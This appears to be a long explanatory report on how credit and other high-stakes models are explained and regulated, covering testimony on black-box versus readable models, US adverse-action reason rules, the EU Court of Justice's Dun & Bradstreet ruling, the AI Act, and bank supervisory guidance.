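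The formula assumes that training ended at a single best set of numbers, which is rarely true of large networks, so its estimates can be poor. Even so, by 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had applied a version of it to language models with up to 52 billion adjustable numbers. They found that the influence on an output was usually spread over many documents, which makes a short list of sources incomplete. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a language model's output and its training text, though a match does not show that the passage caused the output.

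Capps was therefore right that a neural network does not come with a list of the records behind each decision, but wrong that nobody can produce one. The problem is also much smaller for a bank than for a chatbot company. A credit model on tabular data may take only minutes to train, so the bank can delete a suspicious record, retrain the model and compare the results. With a tabular foundation model, the bank may not have to train anything, because it supplies the records of past borrowers along with each new application. It can leave out one record and run the model again. This would measure the effect of the bank's own records exactly, but not the effect of the tables the developers used to train the model beforehand.

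Instance-based learning still has an advantage here because its list of cases shows the actual calculation rather than an estimate of it, although the list depends on how the developers define "similar".

### Rudin's proposed rule

Rudin asked the senators for a rule against using black boxes to make decisions that deeply affect people's lives, unless it is impossible to build an equally accurate clear box. The rule would apply to tabular data with uncertain outcomes. At a minimum, she wanted it to cover bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. She would allow exceptions where a model is 100% accurate or where people can easily check its result.

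Rudin is a university researcher and was not selling a product, but she has argued for clear boxes for years, and her reputation benefits if regulators agree with her. Her lab also built the seizure score 2HELPS2B, which she used as an example. Outsiders can judge the score for themselves from its published tests on new patients.

Her rule allows a black box if it is more accurate, so a hospital could use one that found more cancers than any readable model. Capps was stricter and made no exception for accuracy in decisions that affect people's lives.

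A bank that wants to use a black box would have to show that no scorecard is good enough, which is hard to prove. It could build a few scorecards badly and report that they all fell short. Critics could disprove this by building a better one, but they would need the bank's loan records, which it can refuse to release. FICO avoided this problem in its contest by releasing anonymized applications to outside teams. A regulator could ask banks for something similar, or have its own staff look for a good scorecard using the confidential data.

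"Equally accurate" also needs a definition. A small test can't detect small gaps, so many models would look equal, which would usually favour the clear box. With a million cases, a bank could show that its black box was better by a tenth of a point and claim the exemption. The regulator would have to decide beforehand how large a gap matters. This is more pressing now that tabular foundation models have widened the gap on at least some kinds of data.

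In her earlier paper against black boxes, Rudin suggested a weaker rule that would avoid some of this. A company that introduces a black box would have to report how accurate clear-box methods are on the same task. It would not have to prove that no better clear box exists, and a court, hospital or regulator could see how much accuracy the black box adds. A company could still make only a half-hearted attempt at a clear box, but competitors could try to beat its published figure.

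The Senate proposal does not specify whether a company may keep its clear box secret. Rudin addressed secrecy partly by calling for tests with public results. She wanted NIST, which already tests face recognition programs that any company can submit, to do the same for other high-stakes systems. One of her examples was DNA software in New York City that went out of use after a judge ordered its code released and outsiders found problems. She also warned that a model built for one purpose, such as bail, may perform badly when an agency reuses it for another, such as parole. An agency could make that mistake with a scorecard as easily as with a neural network, and would have to test the model on parole cases to find out whether it works there.

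### More comparisons than atoms

Merrill, a former chief information officer at Google, was the chief executive of ZestFinance, which sold lenders software for building and explaining machine-learning models. In June 2019, he told a House task force on AI that machine-learning models were opaque and "inherently biased", that most methods for explaining them didn't work, and that his company had developed some that did (House Financial Services Committee transcript, 2020).

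A representative asked how hard it was to build a good explanation method. Merrill answered that the hard part is finding out which signals (his word for features) act together inside the model, which means comparing all pairs. With 100 signals, he said, that would take more computations than there are atoms in the universe.

It would not. The usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is about 10^80.

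| What to compare, with 100 signals | How many there are |
|---|---|
| Pairs | 4,950 |
| Groups of three | 161,700 |
| Groups of any size | about 10^30 |
| Orderings of all the signals | about 10^158 |

Only the number of orderings exceeds the number of atoms. Merrill may have had orderings in mind, since Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, are averages over them. But the formula requires evaluating each group of signals only once, however many orderings contain it, which reduces the task to about 10^30 groups. At a billion groups per second, that would still take about 40 trillion years, so his other remark, about computing until the sun burns out, was correct. With 266 signals or more, which is common in machine-learning credit models, even the number of groups exceeds the number of atoms.

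Checking every pair of signals, however, takes little computation. For one applicant, an engineer can run the model on the original application, on 100 versions with one signal changed, and on 4,950 versions with two changed. An ordinary computer can usually finish these 5,051 runs in seconds or minutes. This check would miss effects that need three or more signals, but there are shortcuts for some of those, such as Tree SHAP for models made of decision trees.

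The mistake made an ordinary engineering problem sound impossible without the special mathematics that Merrill's company was selling. He told the task force that the company's mathematicians could shorten the calculation and still prove the answer correct, but he did not explain how. Later tests on credit models by Blattner and colleagues give some support to his low opinion of rival methods, though more for LIME than for SHAP.

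### The used-car lender

Merrill gave the example of a used-car lender whose model had two signals that seemed harmless. Loans on high-mileage cars were riskier, and borrowers from a particular state were slightly less risky. Together, he said, the two signals predicted that a borrower was African American and more likely to be refused.

He used this as an argument for explaining black boxes, but a clear box could have had the same problem. A compliance officer could read a scorecard's separate lines on mileage and state and approve both, because the scorecard would not show the race of the people who drive high-mileage cars in that state. To discover that, the lender would need data on borrowers' race or estimates of it.

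With such data, the lender could compare refusal rates between groups without understanding the model. Reading the model then helps staff find out which signals cause the difference and what would happen if they removed one. But lenders often don't record race, and estimates of it can be controversial. French Hill, the task force's senior Republican, complained at the same hearing that a federal agency had used surnames and postcodes to guess which car buyers might have suffered discrimination. Nicol Turner-Lee of the Brookings Institution, a research organization, raised the possibility of letting companies use demographic information in supervised experiments to reduce bias.

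Merrill also reported that lenders using his company's software approved 10% more credit card applications, 15% more car loans and 51% more personal loans, with no increase in defaults. If these figures are right, they are a serious argument for machine learning, because many people got credit they would otherwise have been refused. But he was comparing the software with traditional credit scores, so the figures don't show whether a modern clear box, such as an explainable boosting machine, would have achieved most of the same gain.

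Bill Foster, who chaired the hearing, cited a working paper by Berkeley researchers which found that algorithmic lenders discriminated 40% less than face-to-face lenders on mortgages. He suggested that algorithms don't have to be perfect if they are much better than current practice. A loan officer's reasoning is opaque too. This is a good reason not to reject a lending model merely for being imperfect, but it gives a bank no reason to prefer an opaque model to a readable one that discriminates just as little.

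Merrill wanted regulators to use their existing powers to require audits and set high standards for building and checking models. Another witness, Bonnie Buchanan, a finance professor at the University of Surrey, went further and said that lenders should avoid models whose workings people cannot determine. Both proposals would have restricted careless lenders, and Merrill's would also have increased demand for companies like his.

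### Where openness ends for a vendor

Liam Owens founded Semantics 21, which sells software that helps police find images of child sexual abuse and identify the victims. In October 2021 he gave evidence to the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee for *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021). Asked how to balance openness with commercial confidentiality, he said his company would gladly explain to the public, the police or a committee how its algorithms work, up to the point where a competitor could copy them. He did not trust patents to prevent copying, because someone could make a small change or copy the product in a country where the patent did not apply.

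This is a real problem for a small company that has spent years on a product, but Owens's principle has an awkward effect on clear boxes. A company that sells a neural network can describe its design in detail and still keep secret the trained numbers a competitor would need to reproduce it, whereas a company that sells a scorecard reveals the whole product when it shows the table. If every vendor followed the principle, the public would often see the least of the models that are easiest to understand.

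Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who studies law and technology, replied that vendors refuse to explain a system either because they don't want to or because they don't know how it works, and that neither reason is acceptable in criminal justice. She said that if a vendor calls its system too complex to explain, the police may be better off with a simpler one, and cited Rudin's research finding that simple models can do just as well.

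Wachter also offered a compromise, a tool developed by her team. She said that it lets people understand even the most complex algorithms without revealing trade secrets, and that Google, Amazon, IBM and Vodafone were using it. She did not describe it at the hearing, but it is presumably based on the counterfactual explanations that she and two colleagues proposed in 2017. Their use by large companies shows that such explanations are practical, but not that they let anyone "fully understand" a model, as she put it. A prisoner could learn from an accurate counterfactual that he would have got parole with one fewer conviction, and still not know how the model treats his age or address. Trade secrets are not fully protected either, because a competitor who collects enough counterfactuals can start to reconstruct the model, as NIST has warned about explanations in general.

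David Lewis, a former deputy chief constable who had led on ethics for Britain's police chiefs, said that the police should never buy a black box whose algorithm they cannot understand. If a system is too sensitive to publish, he would bring in independent specialists vetted by the police, as they already do for covert tactics. This would address Owens's worry about copying, and the specialists could look for errors that no outsider would otherwise find. But the person affected by a decision would still have to trust the specialists, who would be examining the system in general rather than the decision about him.

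### Accuracy claims and a public register

Owens, who works in the digital forensics industry, said that marketing often led companies to advertise numbers they did not understand. A company might claim 97% accuracy at detecting child abuse images based on a controlled test on only 100 people, he said, and no one held it accountable afterwards. Lewis recalled vendors who had pitched the police on products that existed only as a few screenshots.

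Even a truthfully reported accuracy of 97% can mislead. Suppose that a seized computer holds a million pictures, 1,000 of them illegal, and that a program classifies both kinds correctly 97% of the time. It flags 970 of the illegal pictures and misses 30, but it also flags 29,970 harmless ones, so about 97% of the pictures it flags are harmless. Investigators could still save a great deal of work by starting with about 31,000 pictures instead of a million, but it would be disastrous if the police treated every flagged picture as evidence.

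Owens made much the same distinction. His company's software sorts material the police have already seized to show investigators where to look first. A person then decides what each picture shows. He thought systems that make predictions about people, or recognize them on live cameras, needed different treatment. Rudin's exception for results that humans can easily check would probably cover his product too, at least for the pictures somebody looks at.

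Accuracy is harder to establish for predictions about people. Wachter pointed out that when a system recommends keeping a prisoner in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have reoffended if released. Clear-box systems have this problem too, because understanding how a system works doesn't show what the prisoner would have done.

The Lords also asked about a public register of the algorithms that the justice system uses. Owens feared that a register would stifle innovation if police could buy only listed products, because a new company could not afford the research needed to qualify. When Baroness Kennedy, a committee member, asked for an example of an innovation that regulation had blocked, he described the cost and conditions of access to a British database of abuse images through an American organization. She replied that this sounded like a financial obstacle rather than a regulatory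 one.

His fear makes more sense for a register that works as a licence than for one that only lists what the police use. Lewis supported a list, and the National Police Chiefs' Council had already adopted his recommendation to keep a catalogue. But he called it a "massive task" and wondered how much the public would learn from the algorithms themselves. Wachter wanted the register to include training data, test results and oversight arrangements. The public would probably learn most from the test results, since people can compare error rates without reading code.

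### From explaining models to testing them

The companies' emphasis had changed by December 2025, when the House Financial Services Committee held a hearing on AI in finance and housing. Four of the five witnesses came from Google Cloud, Nasdaq, the property website Zillow and the security company Palo Alto Networks, according to the committee's staff memo, *From Principles to Policy* (2025). The fifth came from Public Citizen, a consumer group.

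Google Cloud sells AI to banks. In *Testimony of Jeanette Manfra* (2025), its head of risk and compliance asked regulators to specify what documentation they expect for AI models. She also asked them to consider evidence of safety besides explainability, such as tests of a model's results and grounding, which means tying the model's answers to reliable source material. She wanted regulators to recognize monitoring, testing and human oversight as suitable controls.

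This is a reasonable request for much of what banks do with AI. If a model summarizes documents, a bank can learn more by comparing the summaries with the documents than by tracing billions of internal numbers. The request also suits a company whose most valuable models are black boxes. But Google Cloud sells a product for which testing is not enough. Its anti-money-laundering system gives each of a bank's customers a risk score based on their transactions and connections. Good test results show that the scores are usually right, but an innocent customer whose account the bank has frozen needs to know what made her look suspicious. The bank may not want to tell her, because real launderers could use the same information. Its own investigators still need it, at least so they can quickly find an innocent explanation, such as the sale of a house.

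Manfra said that Google itself uses explainability tools to interpret predictions and look for bias, and she did not ask regulators to drop explainability. She asked them to treat compliance with global standards as presumptive evidence that a bank is managing its models properly. This would give banks a clearer idea of what to do, but a regulator who thought a certified model was unsafe would have to overcome that presumption.

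The consumer side also talked mostly about results. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told the committee that fairness means automated systems "should not produce discriminatory outcomes", as reported in PYMNTS's *Capitol Hill Confronts AI’s Growing Grip on Financial Services*. A lender can test for that without inspecting its model. Branch (2025) devoted much of his written testimony, *From Principles to Policy*, to defending state AI laws against attempts in Washington to override them. Zillow's witness wanted national rules because a digital assistant might otherwise have to behave differently in each state.

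Three months earlier, witnesses at a House subcommittee had put more weight on transparency and explainability, according to PYMNTS's *House Hearing Spotlights Banking’s AI Promise and Pitfalls*. They also favoured regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under relaxed rules, as long as the sandboxes included strong consumer protection.

Of these ideas, the sandboxes made the most progress. Hill had supported them at the 2019 hearing, and by 2025 he chaired the full committee and had introduced a bill to create them. The staff memo lists six measures, and none of its summaries includes a duty to use a clear box or explain a decision. A draft resolution supporting AI in finance acknowledges that complex and opaque models may cause "explainability challenges" (House Financial Services Committee, 2025). It adds that companies using AI must still obey anti-discrimination laws.

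In August 2026 the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) urged Congress to require that AI models in consumer finance be transparent and explainable. It warned of black boxes that have "a veneer of objectivity" but may never have been validated. It therefore asked for both explanation and testing, which the company witnesses tended to present as alternatives or supplements.

### When no clear box is on offer

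The House witnesses in 2019 argued about credit models, which a lender could replace with a scorecard. The companies that appeared before Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights in January 2026 build language models, and nobody has an interpretable version of those to sell.

Iulian Serban is the research director at LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He called current language models "brittle black boxes" whose behaviour their makers cannot predict. LawZero says it is developing a safer kind of AI. Its first product will be a guardrail, a separate system that checks the output of existing models. Donors and government grants fund this work, so Serban was not looking for customers in the usual sense, but he too was recommending his own organization's design. He offered no test results because the work had only just begun. Unless people can read the guardrail's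 own steps, its users will also have to judge it by testing.

James Drayson, whose company Locai Labs adapts open-source language models to compete with ChatGPT, said that each developer currently decides for itself which tests are enough before release. His company had chosen not to offer its chatbot to people under 18. When a developer can't predict what its model will do, restricting who can use it may be a more effective precaution than an explanation.

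Firth-Butterfield gave companies the more modest advice not to use generative AI where older kinds would do. A bank following this advice would not use a chatbot to choose between loan applicants when a scorecard could do it. She also wanted organizations to tell people whenever AI is involved, because people can't seek a remedy for an AI's mistakes if they don't know it was used in the decision.

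### Inside the organizations

Some users of black boxes don't want an explanation. Sean Casten, a member of the 2019 task force, had run an energy company with about 60 customers and built an algorithm to predict how much energy they would use. It greatly improved the company's revenue forecasts but alarmed the customers because "they had no idea how we did this, and neither did I". The algorithm predicted total use well, but it was worse for a single customer and hopeless for one customer's use of chilled water in May, and he knew not to use it for those questions.

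Casten could manage without an explanation because he wanted only the total, in which his errors partly cancelled out. A lender, by contrast, has to decide on each applicant. Its model may predict the number of defaults among 10,000 borrowers very well and still be wrong about many of them, and a refused applicant cares only about the prediction made for them.

Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organizations for a 2020 study of how organizations use explanations. Most of the explanation methods in use were for machine-learning engineers looking for faults in the models, not for the people the models affected. The interviews predate today's language models, and a few dozen organizations can't represent a whole economy. But the result fits what post-hoc methods do well, which is to give engineers leads to check.

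It also means that a company can truthfully tell legislators that it uses explainable AI even if no customer has ever seen an explanation. Legislators could ask who receives the explanations and what those recipients have changed as a result.

Many firms do not fully understand the AI they use. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, 34% said they understood it completely and 46% said they understood it only partially. The firms understood models from outside suppliers less well than those they had built themselves, and suppliers provided about a third of all reported uses. These are the firms' own assessments, so they may overstate their understanding. The figures also cover every use of AI, including harmless ones such as searching internal documents, so they don't show how many lenders don't understand why their systems refuse applicants.

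Owens's line between openness and copying therefore affects banks as well as the public. If a supplier keeps its model secret, the bank may have to explain refusals that it cannot investigate. Wachter advised public bodies to use their purchasing power before they sign, by demanding access to the system and letting independent researchers try to reproduce the vendor's results. Lewis suggested paying in stages, testing with the people who will use the system, and writing break clauses into the contract. A bank could do the same. It would at least need the right to run altered applications through the supplier's model. Without that right, its staff could not find out whether paying down a credit card would have changed the decision.

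## What does the law require a deployed system to explain?

A US bank that buys a secret scoring model still has to tell refused applicants why it turned them down. Congress added this duty in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the bank to give specific reasons and to name the principal ones. The bank can't just write that an applicant missed the passing score or did not meet its internal standards. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit.

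The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, explains the requirements in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. The reasons it gives must describe factors it actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, because the applicant would find it odd. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

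The commentary also does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". This does little harm with a familiar factor such as missed payments, since everyone knows that more of them is worse. It matters more with a complex model, in which the same factor can raise the estimated risk at one level and lower it at another.

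### Turning points into reasons

Lenders usually state their reasons as reason codes, short standard phrases such as "proportion of credit limit in use too high". A scorecard does not produce these codes by itself. The applicant with 75% credit use, one missed payment and a five-year-old account scored 5 + 20 + 15 = 40 points, and the bank required 60. To say which feature hurt her most, the bank has to compare her points with somebody else's:

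| Compared with | Credit use | Missed payments | Account age | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum points (35, 40, 25) | 30 behind | 20 behind | 10 behind | credit use |
| Average applicant at the pass mark (10, 35, 15) | 5 behind | 15 behind | level | missed payment |
| Average of all applicants (20, 25, 15) | 15 behind | 5 behind | level | credit use |

The averages are invented, but the scorecard could produce them. Only three combinations of bands add up to exactly 60. Suppose 12 recent applicants scored 60. Ten of them used most of their credit limit but had missed no payments (5 + 40 + 15). One had low credit use, one missed payment and a new account (35 + 20 + 5), and one had low credit use, several missed payments and an old account (35 + 0 + 25). They average 10 points for credit use, 35 for payment history and 15 for account age. Most people who only just got a loan were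 also heavy card users, so the refused applicant differs from them in her missed payment rather than her card use.

The commentary names two acceptable methods. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of either people at or slightly above the pass mark or all applicants. The lender can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. In this example the two named methods give different main reasons, although the model is completely readable and nobody has made a mistake.

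Comparing an applicant's points with the maximum is not one of the named methods, so a lender that does this would have to check that the results are similar enough to those of a named method. Here it ranks credit use first, as comparison with the average of all applicants does, but it also makes account age look like a problem. The applicant matches both averages on account age, and an older account would have raised her score only to 50. Listing account age in the letter would give her reason to worry about something that could not have got her the loan.

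With three features, the bank can list both credit use and the missed payment. The choice of baseline matters more when a model uses hundreds of features and the letter has room for only four, because the baseline can then determine whether a feature appears at all.

The pass-mark average is the easiest baseline to justify, because the applicant wants to know why she fell short and this method compares her with people who barely passed. But it lists the missed payment first, which she can't quickly change. Using less of her credit limit could have got her the loan, and a helpful lender would add that counterfactual to the letter.

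The bank should choose its baseline before seeing the cases and apply it to everyone, so that staff can't pick whichever reason suits them. It also has to recalculate the averages from time to time. If it raises the pass mark, a different group of people will be close to it, and the main reason for a refusal may change even though the points in the scorecard haven't.

A lender that uses a black-box model faces the same choice and must also pick an explanation method. For a scorecard, SHAP with an average as its baseline gives exactly the gaps in the table.

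The applicant may also receive a second list under another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. These factors explain the score, which may come from an outside agency, and under the CFPB's commentary they do not replace the reasons for the refusal. The two lists can differ because they may come from different models with different baselines.

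### The circulars of 2022 and 2023

The CFPB applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify them. A lender cannot defend itself by saying it does not understand its own model, and it may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons.

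The CFPB circular was a conditional ban on black-box models. Whether it had much effect depended on how well post-hoc explanations work, which the circular covers only in a footnote. The CFPB notes there that these explanations approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. Validation is hard in practice, since even Blattner and colleagues had only indirect tests of explanation tools. Depending on how strict it was, a regulator could have accepted those tests as validation or used the footnote against most machine-learning lenders.

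The CFPB's second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with vague reasons. The CFPB provides sample letters with a checklist of common reasons, and some lenders ticked the nearest one. This breaks the law if the nearest reason is not the real one. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough, even if the lender believes the profession predicts income. A lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references".

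Complex models use some data from sources that a borrower would not expect. The circular cites a 2008 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission against the credit card company CompuCredit. The commission alleged that the company had limited people's credit because they shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. According to the CFPB, a letter in such a case would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the type of goods, rather than just "purchasing history". The CFPB argued that specific wording is especially important because a lender does not have to explain how a factor relates to repayment. Someone who reads "purchases at pawn shops" can at least dispute the purchases or object to the lender considering them.

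### What binds US lenders now

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The bureau gave three reasons in its Federal Register notice (2025): it now wanted to issue guidance only where that was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies; it was cutting back its enforcement and so had less need of guidance; and nobody was entitled to rely on documents that were not binding. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" and that it might reissue some of the guidance after a review.

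Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty comes from the Act, Regulation B and the official commentary. The circulars had stated that they imposed no legal requirements on anyone outside the bureau. The commentary still requires lenders to name the factors they actually scored. Diane Thompson of NCLC, which represents consumers, said "The law is still the law" and pointed out that companies can still face private lawsuits and that consumers' lawyers can still cite the circulars for their reasoning. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) gives the same account of the law and describes how lenders can check whether an explanation method is reliable in the setting where they use it.

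Even so, a lender that refuses people because of their profession and writes "insufficient projected income" can now argue that no rule in force deals with that wording. A court would have to decide from the regulation's more general language. The bureau is also less likely to sue, since it has said it will enforce only where a statute requires it to. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can still act.

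The CFPB's amendments to Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July 2026, affect what the letters can achieve. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. The most important removes the "effects test", under which a lender could break the law through a neutral-looking practice that harmed a protected group more than others. The other two narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers challenged the changes in federal court on 29 October.

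The reasons ECOA requires lenders to give are meant to inform borrowers and discourage discrimination, because a lender that must explain its decisions will find it harder to hide a bad motive. They do not work well against proxies. The used-car lender described to Congress in 2019 could have sent truthful letters citing mileage and home state, and none would have shown that the two together correlated with race. Comparing refusal rates between groups could reveal the pattern, but under the amended regulation that comparison is no longer enough to establish a violation.

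From 1 January 2027, Colorado will take a different approach. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose that they used AI in a decision, show the customer all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and provide a way to correct errors. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend the definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection.

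An applicant can find mistakes more easily in a full list of the data than in a list of four reasons. If the bank has recorded a missed payment that never happened, the applicant can see it even if it was only the fifth most important factor. The full list explains the decision much less well, because it would be just as long for a model that ignored most of the data as for one that used all of it. Federal law requires the reasons anyway, so a borrower in Colorado should get both.

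### The European right to an explanation

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a purely automated decision that significantly affects them, whether about credit or anything else. Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the argument on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, case C-203/22.

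The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that it did not have to reveal more because of its trade secrets. It lost in 2019, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged that decision before an administrative court in Vienna, which asked the Court of Justice what the right to an explanation covers.

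The phone company had refused the contract, but the credit agency owed her the explanation because of an earlier ruling. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. Without that ruling, the agency could have said that it had not made the decision, and the phone company might not have known the logic behind the score.

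The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and she must be able to tell which of her personal data the agency used and how. A complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, would not be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step, because she could not be expected to understand either. But the agency could not avoid this duty by saying that the calculation was too complex to explain.

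The Court also suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. For the applicant with 40 points, it could read: "You were using 75% of your credit limit. If you had been using less than 30%, you would have passed." She learns more from this than from a US letter that gives the reason as "credit limit in use". But she doesn't learn how the bank treats her other data, so one counterfactual may not satisfy the rest of the ruling.

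Under this standard, publishing the whole model is not necessarily an adequate explanation. The three-row scorecard is short enough that a bank could probably send it to applicants with a few words of guidance. A hospital readmission model with more than 4,000 terms is also a clear box, but a printout of it would fail for the same reason that disclosing an algorithm does. A bank with a neural network could give a better explanation by running the network a few times and reporting the counterfactuals.

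The Court ruled that a company can't withhold an explanation merely by claiming that it would reveal a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. The Court therefore held that EU law does not allow a national rule, such as Austria's, that generally excludes access when it would endanger a business secret.

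This arrangement is close to the one David Lewis proposed for the British police, in which vetted specialists examine what the public can't see. Its advantage is that the authority looks at one person's case instead of the system in general, but the process is slow. The Court answered more than five years after the 2019 judgment, in a dispute over a contract worth €10 a month, and few refused customers would keep going for that long.

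### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions that are automated in substance, so a bank can avoid it by having a loan officer look at the score and make a real decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act does cover that case. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

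High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, though not detecting financial fraud, and many systems used in hiring, benefits and policing. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, and EU or national law can make exceptions.

Its wording requires less explanation of the model than the Dun & Bradstreet ruling does. A bank might comply by telling the applicant in writing that the software gave her a high risk score, that the loan officer treated the score as decisive, and that the main element was her payment record. She would then know how the officer used the score, which neither a scorecard nor SHAP can show, but not necessarily how the software calculated it. Courts have so far had little opportunity to decide how much detail is enough.

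Article 13 of the Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule about design. A clear box would make compliance easier, but good instructions and a post-hoc tool might too.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the requirements for the listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, but it covers only systems that the chapter classifies as high-risk, so a refused applicant probably can't rely on it before December 2027. The GDPR right already applies, so until then a European bank has fewer duties to explain its final decision if a person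 makes it than if software does.

### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors care about explanations mainly because they want to know whether a model could lose the bank money. Their main document in the United States since 17 April 2026 has been the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance replaces a version from 2011 and is mostly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

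SR 26-2 treats complexity as a source of risk and calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by independent experts with enough influence to force changes. It says reviewers can check that some models are soundly designed by examining the theory behind them, while for others it may be more practical to use measures of interpretability or compare the model with other models. An explanation is thus one of several forms of evidence, which is close to what Google Cloud had asked Congress for four months earlier.

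Bank regulators' updated guidance on risk management models sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because they are new and changing quickly. According to *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, the OCC also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models at the same time.

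The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical or economic theory behind them. A scorecard with points from logistic regression is easy to read but still counts as a model that needs validation. The most readable systems, such as a list of refusal rules that a manager wrote from experience, may not count as models, so the guidance does not ensure that anyone tests them, even though they could make more mistakes than the scorecard.

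The agencies accept that a bank may never see the code, data or method behind a model from an outside supplier. They still expect the bank to understand the model's design and performance, have it validated and keep monitoring its results. These expectations help a bank negotiate a contract, because it can tell the supplier what its supervisor will ask about. However, they do not require the supplier to let the bank run altered applications through the model, which the bank would need to do to explain a refusal.

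In November 2026 the OCC (2026) added a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. It covers credit decisions among other uses and applies mostly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Examiners are to give more weight to the consequences of a system's failure than to its sophistication, so a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks themselves.

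Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework ignores the risk of AI refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision that involves AI, and independent audits of lending models. ECOA already requires reasons for such decisions, so the guarantee would add little to the law unless it also restored the CFPB's position that complexity is no excuse for failing to give them. The audits would add more, because a refused applicant currently has no practical way to check whether the reasons in her letter are true.

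In their 2025 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that most existing guidance on models requires explainability only implicitly, through duties to document, validate and review, and was written with simpler models in mind. Banks can struggle to meet these duties with complex AI models, and post-hoc explanation methods can be inaccurate or unstable. The paper suggests that supervisors could accept less explainability in return for better performance if the bank manages the added risk. When a model helps determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit its use to certain kinds of loans or set a minimum for the resulting requirement.

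A capital floor limits the damage from a model's errors, so it protects depositors and the financial system even if nobody understands the model. It does not help an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses. Refusing a good customer costs a bank only the profit on one loan, so a supervisor concerned with losses has little reason to investigate.

### Whether any rule requires a clear box

None of these rules requires a lender to use a clear box. The CFPB's 2022 circular came closest, but it would still have allowed a black box with accurate reasons. The rules differ in how hard they make it to use a black box. The kind of counterfactual the Court of Justice suggested suits black boxes well, because the bank can easily confirm it. The US duty to name principal reasons is harder to meet with a black box, because someone has to decide how much each feature contributed to the decision, even when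 the features matter mainly in combination.

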